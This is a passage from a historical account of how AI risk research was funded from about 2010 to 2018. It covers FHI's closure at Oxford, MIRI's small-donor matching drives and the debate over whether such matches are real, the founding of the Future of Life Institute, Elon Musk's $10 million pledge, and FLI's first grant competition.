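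Oxford has never publicly explained its decision to close FHI. It told the Oxford Times that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research", and told the student newspaper Cherwell that the decision had been difficult (*Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*). Bostrom told Ough that the university had privately said it lacked the administrative capacity to manage FHI. Sandberg blamed "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy".

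Nearly all the detailed accounts come from FHI's side, since the university and the head of the Faculty declined to answer Ough's questions. But some of FHI's own people also put part of the blame on FHI. Sandberg admitted that it had invested too little in university politics and had handled its growth badly. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it had "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led the research scholars, resigned in 2021 with a letter criticizing Bostrom for delegating poorly and putting his own research before relations with the university. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, but this did not win it better terms, and FHI's staff thought the request had annoyed Oxford.

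Scandals in 2022 and 2023 may have weakened FHI further, but they came too late to explain the freeze. Fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, a major supporter of related causes, came to light in late 2022. In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologized for a racist email he had written in 1996. The university suspended him, investigated, and cleared him that August. According to Bostrom, when he later asked whether the email had influenced FHI's closure, the university said it had not.

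Comparing FHI with two other groups at Oxford helps separate the effect of the Faculty from that of FHI's own conduct. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied similar questions in the same Faculty, outlasted FHI, perhaps because its work looked more like ordinary academic philosophy and economics. FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape the Faculty's restrictions and did well as an independent nonprofit. FHI's senior staff also discussed leaving, or moving to a college or the physics department, but they valued the connection with Oxford and stayed.

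## 2010–2015: Small donors and matching drives

FHI and CSER sought money mainly from grantmakers, while the Singularity Institute relied increasingly on people who had read Yudkowsky online. Thiel and Tallinn were still among its largest donors, but by the summer of 2013 it could raise $400,000 in under six weeks from a few dozen people.

### Who the donors were

In early 2014 MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given it more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come across it. About 35 people answered, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014). Twenty-one had found it through posts on *Overcoming Bias* or LessWrong by Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher. Another four had found it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, his fan fiction serialized from 2010 to 2015. In total, about 70 percent of the donors who replied had discovered MIRI through his writing.

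In MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014), an anonymous donor recounts deciding to give because LessWrong had persuaded them that Friendly AI was more pressing than the causes they had cared about before. The donor also read MIRI's blog and papers and checked some facts, but described this as largely a sanity check after discussions on LessWrong had already settled the matter.

MIRI did not publish its donors' occupations, but many of those who can be identified were programmers. Loren Merritt, who has given $750,000, developed x264, a widely used program for compressing video. Others worked for large technology companies that matched their employees' gifts. MIRI counted these employer matches towards its fundraising targets, along with six months of any pledged monthly gift.

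The institute used LessWrong, Facebook and a monthly newsletter to reach its supporters, and each drive had a deadline and a public progress bar. According to MIRI's *2013 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2013), the institute announced on Facebook at 8:45 on the last evening of that summer's drive that it was $555 short, and Benjamin Hoffman gave that amount eight minutes later.

### What a matched gift adds

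In a matching drive, a few large donors first pledge a sum to the charity. The pledges for MIRI's 2013 summer drive totaled $200,000. The charity then announces that the pledges will match every other gift, dollar for dollar, until the deadline or until the pledged money runs out. When the drive ends, the large donors pay the amount that was matched.

A matched $100 gift to MIRI adds $200 to total charitable giving only if the large donors would otherwise have kept the matching $100. If they would have given it to MIRI anyway, the small donor has added only $100. If they would have given it to another charity, MIRI gains $200 but the other charity loses $100.

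Even a sincere matching pledge may not increase what a donor's gift adds, because a drive that reaches its cap uses up all the matching money whether or not that donor gives. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the large donors would withhold unclaimed money, and a 20 percent chance that the drive would fall short without the gift. If the two are independent, a $100 gift has a 10 percent chance of bringing in another $100, so it adds $110 on average.

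Even when a foundation pays only the matching funds that donors claim, small donors' gifts may not increase a charity's budget. *The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a foundation that wants to fill a charity's $5 million gap. The foundation offers to match up to $2.5 million in donations, but it plans to make up any shortfall afterwards. The charity ends up with $5 million whether small donors give nothing or $2 million, so their gifts only save the foundation money.

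Karnofsky described the general problem with matching drives in December 2011, in GiveWell's *Why you shouldn’t let “donation matching” affect your giving*. GiveWell had donors planning six-figure gifts who would almost certainly have let it present them as matching funds. It refused because the donors would have given the money anyway, so telling readers that they could double their gifts would have been dishonest. Karnofsky called such matching "illusory" and guessed that it was the norm.

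Karnofsky acknowledged that some matches were real. In "coordination" matching, a charity needs a fixed sum for a specific purpose, and a large donor will pay part of it only if others pay the rest. In "influence" matching, a large donor really does give only if others do, to draw them to a particular charity. Karnofsky objected to influence matching too, arguing that a donor who responds may be moving money away from a better charity, and rewards the large donor for making an unconditional gift conditional.

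About 20 people put up a $125,000 match for the Singularity Institute that summer. A LessWrong reader doubted that these regular supporters would withhold any money if strangers gave less, and asked whether they had signed an agreement to spend the rest on a giant party. Guy Srinivasan, whose share was $1,100, replied in the comments that if donors claimed only 80 percent of the match, he would give 80 percent of his share and spend the remainder on a party he would not otherwise have held.

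Srinivasan admitted to Karnofsky that the scheme felt somewhat like extortion. Karnofsky agreed, and said he preferred to commit to ignoring such offers. If enough donors did the same, a matcher would gain nothing by threatening to waste the money and would give it unconditionally. He said the choice meant weighing a short-run gain for the charity against a long-run effect on how people give. Another commenter, Vipul Naik, saw nothing wrong with influence matching, since the large donor pays for the influence in full and small donors also benefit from the large donor's research into the charity.

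Matching by employers drew little objection. Brian Tomasik, who gave to MIRI, pointed out that Microsoft would match up to $12,000 a year in gifts to any American public charity. The employee chooses the charity, so it would probably not have received Microsoft's money otherwise. In MIRI's 2014 drive, a Microsoft employee's $100 gift could nominally become $400, with $100 from Microsoft and $200 from the drive's backers. If the backers would have given anyway, the employee's gift and Microsoft's match still added $200.

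The match in the institute's 2007 challenge probably did depend on other donors' gifts, at least in part, since Thiel seems to have paid less than he pledged. The later matches look more doubtful. Donors finished the winter 2013 drive three weeks early, according to MIRI (2013), so almost certainly no single gift in it brought in extra matching money. In 2015 MIRI dropped matching. Soares (2015), by then its executive director, explained that the large donors who would normally have put up the match were giving to the drive directly. They were evidently willing to give without any condition, and probably had been in earlier years too.

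The match may still have changed when or how much people gave. A radio fundraiser who commented on Karnofsky's article said that announcing a match brought in more money while it lasted, and that some listeners waited for one before giving. Small gifts also counted towards the public support the institute needed to remain a public charity, whether or not the match was real.

GiveWell itself later offered matching, with safeguards. It looked at each large donor's giving history, asked only for money that the donor would not otherwise have given, and promised to accept no more than other supporters matched. The blog post *GiveWell Donation Matching* still objected that GiveWell was in effect taking the donor's word.

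MIRI now has a firmer kind of match. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI raised $1.8 million from about 350 people in December 2025, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mostly from Tallinn, added $1.6 million. Any unclaimed part of the match would have gone back to Tallinn. But a part-time employee of the fund guessed that it would have given MIRI only a little less without the match. So even when a pledge is binding for one round, it doesn't show what the donor would have done without any matching arrangement.

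### The drives and McCaleb's gift

| Drive | Raised, with any matching | Donors |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2010–11 (Tallinn and Evans) | $250,000 | not stated |
| Summer 2012 | $300,000 | not stated |
| Summer 2013 | $400,000 | "dozens" |
| Summer 2014 | more than $400,000 | more than 100 |
| Summer 2015 (no matching) | $631,957 | 263 |

The 2012 figure comes from MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012) and the 2014 figures from MIRI's *2014 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2014). Each summer total since 2013 equaled or exceeded the one before, and MIRI called 2013 by far its most successful fundraising year up to then. The 2015 drive was the largest MIRI had ever run. The average gift in 2015 was about $2,400, but the typical gift was probably much smaller, because the former matching donors presumably accounted for much of the total.

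The 2015 record also followed the most publicized year for AI risk to that point, which included the publication of *Superintelligence* in 2014 and an FLI conference in January 2015. It is therefore weak evidence about whether matching had been necessary in 2013.

The largest single gift of these years came from Jed McCaleb, who had founded Mt. Gox, an early bitcoin exchange, and created Ripple, a payment network with its own cryptocurrency, XRP. Around January 2014 he gave MIRI about $500,000 worth of XRP. At that day's exchange rate, it was the largest donation MIRI had ever received and was worth more than the entire summer 2013 drive.

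The gift's value was uncertain, however, because MIRI did not plan to convert it all to dollars at once. CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity* noted that the gift would be worth more if XRP rose. MIRI (2014) said it held more XRP than made sense in a diversified portfolio and offered to sell some to its supporters. It is unclear how much the gift finally brought in. MIRI credits McCaleb with a total of $773,137, of which $40,000 was probably a grant he made through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2020. The other $233,000 or so above the original $500,000 valuation may come from later gifts or a higher XRP price.

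McCaleb launched another currency, Stellar, during MIRI's summer drive that year. More than 3,000 Stellar accounts gave MIRI over 850,000 units, which MIRI left out of the drive's total because the price was unstable. These donors may distort the count of past contributors that MIRI often gives to show its breadth of support. The count is now 4,872, and if it includes the Stellar accounts, they make up most of it.

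### MIRI's contributor list

MIRI's public list of donors of $5,000 or more is the best source on its individual supporters, but it gives lifetime totals, so it is hard to tell from the list who funded the work between 2010 and 2015. The table compares the November 2021 version with the April 30, 2026 version.

| Donor | Background | By November 2021 | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jed McCaleb | Creator of Ripple and Stellar | $773,137 | $773,137 |
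| Loren Merritt | Developer of x264 | $750,000 | $750,000 |
| Edwin Evans | Co-founder of Linc Global | $564,197 | $639,196 |
| Richard Schwall | Founder of Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens | $473,730 | $573,730 |
| Brian Cartmell | Large donor in 2007 | $146,700 | $146,700 |
| Mikko Rauhala | Donor since 2004 or earlier | $59,856 | $67,851 |

Evans and Schwall gave again in the 2025 drive. Evans had been donating for more than 20 years by then, and Rauhala had also kept giving.

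MIRI includes matching funds in recent supporters' totals. These are probably mainly employers' matches, since MIRI counted those when it tallied its new large donors for 2013, but they could include money from the matching drives. If MIRI credits the same matching dollar to both the small donor whose gift triggered it and the large donor who paid it, adding up the list counts that dollar twice. MIRI also revises the figures. For example, Paul Crowley's total fell from $84,381 in 2021 to $75,934 in 2026.

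The older version of MIRI's donor list helps with dates because it puts anyone who had given less than $500 since the start of 2015 in a separate group. Apart from the Thiel Foundation, that group has 37 donors, whose gifts total about $830,000, nearly all of which should date from before 2015. That is about half of what Thiel gave. The smaller donors gave at least this much, since the total leaves out Evans, Schwall, Merritt and everyone else who continued to give, as well as anyone who gave less than $5,000 or preferred not to appear.

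### The change to research

The Singularity Institute found it easier to sell the Singularity Summit in December 2012 because it was by then finding supporters more cheaply through the blogs. It dropped "Singularity" from its name the next month, when it became MIRI, and by August 2013 Singularity University was running the institute's old web address. The first summer drive after the sale raised a third more than the last one before it.

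In April 2013 Muehlhauser announced that MIRI would put less effort into public outreach and turn its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI. Michael Anissimov, who had handled publicity, had left in January, and an executive assistant left in April because MIRI's needs had changed. In July, MIRI's *2013 summer matching challenge* (2013) listed for donors six major new papers and six strategic analyses produced since the start of the year.

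About half of the larger donors who answered the 2014 survey said they gave partly because the technical research excited them. This is decent evidence that the change helped with fundraising, but MIRI had asked only people who gave in 2013, so the survey would have missed anyone who preferred the Summit or the rationality training and had stopped giving.

The new program centered on workshops where mathematicians and computer scientists spent a week or more on questions such as how a program could reason reliably about programs like itself. MIRI held the first in November 2012 and five more in 2013, including one in April that lasted three weeks. Nate Soares, then working at Google, attended his first in December 2013. In March 2014 MIRI announced that it had hired him, and in June 2015 he succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director.

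Small gifts paid for only part of this. In January 2014 MIRI said that McCaleb's XRP donation and the winter drive together should let it hire the beginnings of a full-time Friendly AI team. It hired Soares and Benja Fallenstein, which gave it a research team of three, twelve years after the Atkinses stopped paying Yudkowsky's fellowship. By July, according to MIRI's *2014 summer matching challenge* (2014), the two had between them written or co-written four papers and were traveling to present their work at conferences on logic and AI.

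For the 2015 drive, Soares described what MIRI would do at each level of funding. With $250,000, it could add one to three researchers beyond the two starting that summer and keep a year's expenses in reserve. With $500,000, it could grow to ten core researchers within the year. With $1.5 million, it could recruit top mathematicians from around the world and make more competitive offers, and with $6 million, it could build a second team to try a different approach. Donations passed the second target but fell far short of the third.

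### Donors who became researchers

Soares had also donated to MIRI, which credits him with $33,230. The 2021 list shows that he gave less than $500 of this from 2015 on, so most of it came before or soon after he joined the staff. His gifts would have been easier to afford on a software engineer's salary at Google than on a salary at MIRI.

Patrick LaVictoire is the clearest case after Soares of a donor who went on to work at MIRI. He made the gift that completed the winter 2013 drive, using money from what he called his altruism tip jar, and was then a researcher at MIRI until 2017. His donations total $117,199, some of it given in 2015 or later.

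Buck Shlegeris ($72,684), Victoria Krakovna ($33,104) and Richard Ngo ($10,055) are often mentioned in the same way. Shlegeris worked at MIRI and now runs Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. Krakovna co-founded FLI and became a safety researcher at DeepMind, and Ngo worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI. All three gave at least $500 in 2015 or later, and none of their totals has changed since November 2021. Some of their donations may predate 2015, but nothing in the list shows this. Their donations are stronger evidence that MIRI's donors and the field's researchers came from the same circle than that the early drives recruited these three.

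Recruiting some of its donors also cost MIRI money. When its 2019 drive raised less than earlier ones, MIRI gave several reasons, including lower cryptocurrency prices, changes in American tax law, and former donors who had stopped "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) and gone to work on AI risk themselves. This was probably a good exchange for MIRI, which had complained in 2012 that it lacked exceptional mathematicians.

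### Protection and scrutiny

MIRI's supporters had mostly accepted its argument before they gave, so it did not have to persuade them again whenever its plans changed. It dropped its best-known event, changed its name and moved to a little-known kind of mathematics, all within about five months, and its income rose. FHI, by comparison, often had to follow its funders' interests. Government grants were unlikely, and it is hard to see who other than these donors would have paid for MIRI's workshops.

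But most of these donors had learned the argument from the man whose research they were funding, so they were not well placed to notice what he might have left out. This matters less for whether AI was dangerous, on which they turned out to be ahead of most experts, than for whether MIRI's mathematics would make it safer. A programmer who found LessWrong persuasive had no particular ability to judge a paper on logical self-reference, or whether it had anything to do with the AI systems that companies would eventually build.

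The donors did question the institute, however. Brandon Reinhart's *SIAI—An Examination* was a more thorough check of the accounts than any foundation had made, and MIRI now credits him with $50,050 in donations. In the LessWrong discussion of the 2011 drive, readers asked how anyone could tell if the institute's "wildly successful" rationality camp had failed. One complained that the appeal created an artificial sense of urgency, but gave anyway. Such criticism improved the bookkeeping but rarely lost the institute a donation, and the institute could decide how seriously to take it.

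The research also received some outside scrutiny. MIRI discussed its strategy with Karnofsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, in October 2013. Referees read the five papers its staff published at four conferences in the year before the 2015 drive. Referees check whether results are correct and new, but they did not have to decide whether the work was worth funding to reduce the risk from AI.

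In 2016, Open Philanthropy became the first funder to examine that question in depth. It had strong reservations about MIRI's research, and its grant was smaller than what MIRI's supporters had given in the summer of 2015.

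## 2014–January 2015: The Future of Life Institute and Elon Musk's ten-million-dollar pledge

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) grew out of Max Tegmark's acquaintances, who included leading scientists and founders of technology companies, whereas MIRI's supporters had come to it one at a time, mostly through Yudkowsky's essays. FLI tried to win over the AI researchers whom MIRI had mostly failed to reach. Within a year, Elon Musk had pledged it $10 million, more than twenty times what MIRI raised in its 2014 summer drive.

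### The founding

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) traces FLI to his 2014 New Year's resolution to stop complaining about anything unless he had thought seriously about what he could do about it. He had been complaining that technology was growing in power faster than people were learning to manage it. On a book tour that January, he and his wife, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark, planned a nonprofit to work on this problem. She insisted on a positive name, and since Oxford already had the Future of Humanity Institute, they settled on the Future of Life Institute.

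On January 22 the couple had dinner in Santa Cruz with Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist who ran a physics research charity with Tegmark, and persuaded him to join them. The following week Tegmark visited the London offices of DeepMind, which Google had just bought for about $650 million. The visit convinced him that the company might succeed in building the machine it was aiming for. The next evening he described his plan to Tallinn over Skype, and within an hour Tallinn had agreed to give up to $100,000 a year. Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard, became the fifth founder in early February.

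The Future of Life Institute's *Our history* gives its official founding date as May 2014, when the founders incorporated FLI and held a launch event at MIT. According to FLI's *About us*, volunteers coordinated by Krakovna ran it at first, so its costs were low. An early profile, *Future of Life Institute*, lists Tallinn and Matt Wage as seed funders. Wage was a young trader who had gone into finance to give away much of his pay. It is unclear how much he gave, or whether Tallinn paid the full $100,000. Even half of that would have been ten times Tallinn's first check to the Singularity Institute.

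The Singularity Summit had helped to bring these people together. Tegmark had given a talk at one, which the early profile recommends as an introduction to FLI's ideas. The 2010 Summit had also led to Thiel's investment in DeepMind. János Kramár, who organized events for FLI, had been a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute in the summer of 2010. In 2014 he ran two workshops in Boston on MIRI's research.

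According to Timelines, the Summit had lapsed after its sale because Singularity University did not continue the original tradition. Instead of reviving it, FLI's founders planned a closed meeting for the people building AI.

### What moved Musk

Musk's interest in AI risk began with DeepMind. He met Hassabis in 2012 and, by a widely repeated account, told him that people could escape to a Mars colony if AI turned out badly on Earth. Hassabis replied that the AI could follow them there. Musk then invested in the company. In June 2014 he told a television interviewer that he had invested to keep an eye on AI, not to make a profit. Google owned DeepMind by then, so his shares presumably no longer gave him a view of its work.

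Musk then read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. On August 2, 2014, he recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He had been uneasy about AI for some time, and the book probably gave him arguments for that worry. The book affected the field's funding partly through the tweet, which Tegmark saw and which led him to contact Musk. When they spoke by phone a few weeks later, Musk agreed to join FLI's scientific advisory board, attend a conference it was planning, and consider paying for a research program that FLI would announce there.

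Musk's public warnings also caused problems for FLI. That October he spoke at MIT for an hour about space exploration. When a student asked about AI at the end, he said "we are summoning the demon", and most news reports covered little else. Tegmark wanted AI researchers and people worried about AI to find common ground, and he thought such coverage set them against each other.

Musk nearly withdrew. On December 27 Tegmark reached him on a bad line from Uruguay, and Musk said he didn't think the plan would work. He feared that a safety program might give a false sense of security, and that reckless researchers would press ahead while paying lip service to safety. Tegmark argued that the program would make the subject respectable and attract more AI researchers. After the call dropped, Musk emailed that he was happy to give $5 million over three years, and asked whether they should make it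 $10 million.

### Puerto Rico

FLI held its conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan from January 2 to 5, 2015. The group photograph on FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) shows about 80 people. The organizing committee included DeepMind's three founders, the textbook authors Russell and Norvig, and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the skeptical AAAI panel of 2009. Tom Dietterich, by then AAAI's president, and Tom Mitchell, another doubter, also came.

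Attendees worried about AI risk included Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Soares of MIRI, Bostrom and several FHI colleagues, and Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER. Economists, lawyers and several Google executives also attended. Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) includes a biography of Howie Lempel, who was investigating global catastrophic risks for GiveWell's Open Philanthropy Project. Reports from the meeting helped change Karnofsky's mind about the risk.

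Tegmark wanted to shift the conversation "from worrying to working". He thought researchers who would never agree on how frightened to be might still agree on projects worth starting immediately. Accordingly, Saturday's main session was about jobs and economic growth, and Monday's was about law and ethics. A panel on Sunday morning discussed how and when people might build human-level AI, but the organizers asked it to leave the consequences for later. The meeting did not turn to "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" until Sunday afternoon, when Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave talks.

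The organizers also barred journalists, mainly because of the October coverage, and imposed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may not reveal who said what. These precautions probably helped researchers speak freely about a subject that many of their colleagues found embarrassing. But because of them, nearly everything outsiders know about the discussion comes from the organizers, who had strong reasons to remember the participants as agreeing.

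Before the conference, FLI had gathered research ideas from around the world. Russell, two FLI volunteers and FHI's Daniel Dewey had reduced them to a list of priorities, which the participants revised in San Juan. FLI credited Tallinn, CSER and itself with supporting the conference, while CSER (2015) named only Tallinn as the funder. Much of the money was probably his either way, since he was already funding FLI and had paid to keep CSER going.

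### The open letter

The participants passed around an open letter that endorsed the research, and Tegmark wrote that almost all of them signed. FLI published it on January 11. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported more than 70 initial signatories, including Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz, Norvig, the founders of DeepMind and Stephen Hawking. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser signed too.

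The signatories said that AI research was progressing steadily, that its effects on society would probably grow, and that people should study how to gain the benefits while avoiding the pitfalls. They called research on making AI "robust and beneficial" important and timely, and said it could begin now. According to Tegmark, "pitfalls" was the most alarming word in the text. Even people who thought an intelligence explosion was impossible could sign it in good conscience.

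Most of the signatures came after Musk tweeted a link to the letter. Tegmark recalled that the total soon passed 8,000, but that seems too fast, since the editors of *AI Magazine* counted nearly 7,000 when they printed the letter late that year as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The total has since reached 11,251, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Volunteers in Boston and India checked the names in shifts and removed jokes such as "HAL 9000" and "Skynet".

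Barring reporters from the conference did not prevent sensational coverage of the letter. One headline described Musk and Hawking as signing "in hopes of preventing robot uprising", and some editors illustrated their stories with killer robots from the *Terminator* films.

### The pledge and its terms

Musk had told the conference about his gift on the evening of January 4, at the end of the session on the intelligence explosion. Fifteen minutes earlier, his assistant had warned that he might not go through with it. SpaceX was two days from a rocket launch, and its staff didn't want news about Musk to distract from the launch. Aguirre pointed out that the AI researchers didn't want publicity either. They agreed that Musk would leave out the amount and that Tegmark would ask everyone present to keep the gift secret until after the launch.

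The public announcement came on January 15. FLI would run the program and accept applications from anywhere in the world. Most of the money would go to technical research on AI, and the rest to related work in fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. Galef (2015) told FLI's supporters in *January 2015 Newsletter* that applications would open on January 22. FLI could move so quickly because Tegmark and Aguirre had run similar physics grant competitions for years. Open Philanthropy later added money so FLI could make more awards.

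Thiel and Tallinn had mostly given to organizations whose staff then decided what to work on. Musk had advised CSER and praised Bostrom's book, but he gave none of the pledged money directly to CSER, FHI or MIRI. They could apply for it in competition with everyone else, including researchers who had never worked on the subject. The gift was therefore much better at attracting newcomers, but a less dependable source of income for the groups that had sustained the field.

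### Did the gift follow opinion or change it?

Musk presented his pledge as a response to the experts. In the announcement, which Siegel (2015) reproduced for a robotics website in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, he said that leading AI researchers were calling AI safety important. "I agree with them," he added, so he was committing the money that day. When the Future of Life Institute announced the winning projects, it repeated that this widespread agreement had moved him to fund the program.

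The order of events doesn't support this explanation. Musk offered the money on December 27, before the conference met and before anyone outside FLI's circle had seen the letter, and he had been considering it since late summer. Tegmark's version also seems more reliable than the official one, because as FLI's president he had no obvious reason to contradict his own organization's story.

The official version is still partly true. By December Musk had looked over FLI's plans, and he presumably knew that Russell, Norvig and DeepMind's founders were helping to organize the conference. He approved the details of the grants program there, in Tegmark's hotel room, and he could have backed out if the researchers had dismissed the subject.

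Opinion had also begun to shift without Musk, as Selman had noticed among his colleagues. In the spring of 2014, months before Musk's tweet, Russell co-wrote a newspaper article on the dangers of AI with Tegmark, Hawking and the physicist Frank Wilczek. Even the 2009 AAAI panel had favored some research of the kind the letter called for. The biggest change between 2009 and 2015 may have been in how many respected researchers would publicly sign such a request.

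Musk's money and fame then changed opinion further. Some of the first signatories knew that funding was coming, because they had heard him announce a gift a week before the letter appeared. This probably mattered little to the most famous, whose salaries came from Google or large universities, but it gave others a practical reason to take up the subject. The gift was also meant to change opinion, since Musk had overcome his doubts in December after being persuaded that the program would draw AI researchers into the subject.

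Tallinn spent much less than Musk. His contribution of up to $100,000 a year, plus the cost of a conference, gave Musk an organization to donate to and an audience of researchers for the announcement. A year after their Skype call, Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, joked to Tegmark that FLI was the best investment he had ever made.

### Researchers who thought the alarm overdone

Some prominent researchers did not share these concerns. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had spent much of his career at MIT, argued in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about anyone developing malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He thought the worry came from confusing real progress in one part of the field, machine learning, with the far larger task of building a machine with its own intentions. In March 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared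 working to stop AI from turning evil to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Both objections were mainly about timing. They were strong replies to Musk's "summoning the demon" remark but weak replies to the letter, whose signatories took no position on when dangerous machines might arrive. Dietterich, for example, could sign it while still doubting runaway self-improvement. The thousands of signatures are therefore poor evidence of how many researchers had come to share Musk's fear.

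Much of the press took Musk's view no more seriously than Brooks did. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015) reported that he had donated the money to help save the world, "or so he thinks". In 2017 a *Wall Street Journal* reviewer, quoted on Penguin Random House's *Life 3.0* page, wrote that many computer scientists still fiercely resisted the idea of a superintelligent machine running amok. The reviewer added that the idea had gained credence in the past few years, partly thanks to Tegmark. Ng was willing to discuss it, and attended FLI's next AI conference, at Asilomar in California, in January 2017.

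## 2015–2018: How the Future of Life Institute spent Musk's money

FLI distributed Musk's money much as a government science agency would, through an open competition judged by outside experts. It published the call for proposals on January 22, 2015, a week after announcing the pledge, and named the winners on July 1. This was quick for an organization run almost entirely by volunteers, and the haste caused some of the competition's problems.

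### The call for proposals

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) planned to award about $6 million in its 2015 grant round and keep the other $4 million for whichever areas proved most successful. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered two kinds of grant. A project grant, of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, would support a small group for up to three years. A center grant, of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million, would establish a research center on AI policy, whose work would include forecasting how AI might develop. FLI expected about half of the money to go to computer science, a fifth to policy, and the rest to law, ethics, economics and education.

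Every project had to aim at making AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. Computer scientists could study, for example, how to prove that a program meets its specification, or how to make sure that a program that meets it doesn't also do something harmful. FLI also welcomed work on autonomous weapons, unemployment and liability for machines' actions. It gave priority to research that would still matter if AI greatly surpassed its abilities at the time, but it accepted work on near-term problems if solving them might be a first step, so applicants didn't need an opinion about superintelligence.

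In its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) warned researchers against relabeling their existing projects, which it called "fishing for money." FLI said it would not fund such proposals, or renew them if it had funded one by mistake. It also expected that a good candidate for its money would generally be a poor candidate for a grant from NSF or DARPA.

Applicants did not need a degree, a university post or earlier publications on the subject, but winners needed an institution to receive the money. The institution could keep at most 15 percent for overhead such as buildings and administration. FLI recommended the grants, and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation paid them from a donor-advised fund.

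### From 300 applications to 37 awards

Applicants had until March 1 to send a short summary, a rough budget and a résumé. Nearly 300 teams applied, and the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) puts their combined requests at $105 million, an average of about $350,000. Outside reviewers, mostly professors of AI, law and economics, screened the summaries. FLI then invited the best applicants to write full proposals by May 17, and a panel met in late June to rank the proposals and adjust their budgets.

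About one applicant in eight won an award. The 37 awards came to about $7 million, a mean of about $190,000. FLI's totals vary. The individual awards it listed in 2015 add up to $6,704,830, its annual report gave $7.1 million, and Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now gives $6.5 million. The mean is misleading because one center received $1.5 million. The other 36 awards averaged about $145,000, and the median for all 37 was $125,000.

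The awards were small partly because FLI had asked for small budgets. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) quotes an email in which FLI told finalists to expect a much higher success rate for $250,000 projects than for $500,000 ones, and a still higher rate for $100,000 projects. Ten of the 32 project grants were below $100,000, and none reached $350,000. Seven were for exactly $200,000, which suggests that the panel cut larger requests to that amount.

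This approach let FLI support more people, but it made the competition less attractive to well-funded laboratories. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between the two stages. Open Philanthropy, which followed the competition closely, thought the pressure on budgets was probably one reason. It also thought this might partly explain why few awards concerned deep learning, the technique behind most of the advances in AI since then. One exception was a $121,642 grant to Fuxin Li at the Georgia Institute of Technology to study how to predict when a deep network will be wrong.

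### Why Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000

Open Philanthropy was looking for ways to work on AI risk when FLI announced the competition. It considered this the first set of grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on the subject. Good applicants might not try again if FLI had to turn them away, and Open Philanthropy wanted the academics who took part to feel that applying had been worth their time.

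Howie Lempel read the first-stage applications for Open Philanthropy with help from Dario Amodei, who also joined FLI's review panel. They concluded that $6 million would not cover all the promising proposals and that Musk was unlikely to raise his limit. In May they told FLI to expect at least $1 million. At the panel's June meeting, Open Philanthropy settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had judged among the strongest.

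Musk's terms gave Open Philanthropy another reason to contribute, because FLI had to distribute his money at $2 million a year for three years. Most applicants wanted equal yearly payments, so every project that ended after one or two years would leave some of the third year's money unspent. Open Philanthropy's grant let FLI support shorter projects without this problem. Lempel also helped redesign about ten budgets, in some cases by stretching a short project over three years.

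If the listed awards are right, Musk's share of the round was about $5.5 million, or 82 percent. Open Philanthropy later estimated that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding cutoff when it decided to contribute. Its contribution comes to about $148,000 for each of those eight, almost the same as the average project grant. FLI might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other awards.

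Amodei's advice may have mattered as much as the money. He argued for 11 proposals at the end of the first stage, of which ten advanced and four won. Open Philanthropy had the impression that none of the ten would have advanced without him. Lempel thought Open Philanthropy's involvement had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth the substantial amount of his time it took.

Open Philanthropy also learned about working with an organization that was both its partner and a potential grantee. FLI shared all the proposals and written reviews, but it had an incentive to present the applicants favorably. After FLI estimated how many first-stage proposals were of high quality, Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals and found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate implied. Open Philanthropy called a misunderstanding with FLI over the press release its own mistake.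 It decided that in future competitions it would ask people from the relevant academic field to check messages to applicants before they went out.

### What the money paid for

The largest project grant, $342,727, went to Stuart Russell at Berkeley. The Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning* describes his plan to extend inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's behavior and infers the goals behind it. In Russell's version, a person and a machine act together, and the machine must work out what the person wants in order to help. It also has to allow for human limits, since the fact that people haven't cured cancer doesn't mean they don't want to. Russell and three colleagues published a theory of this kind in 2016.

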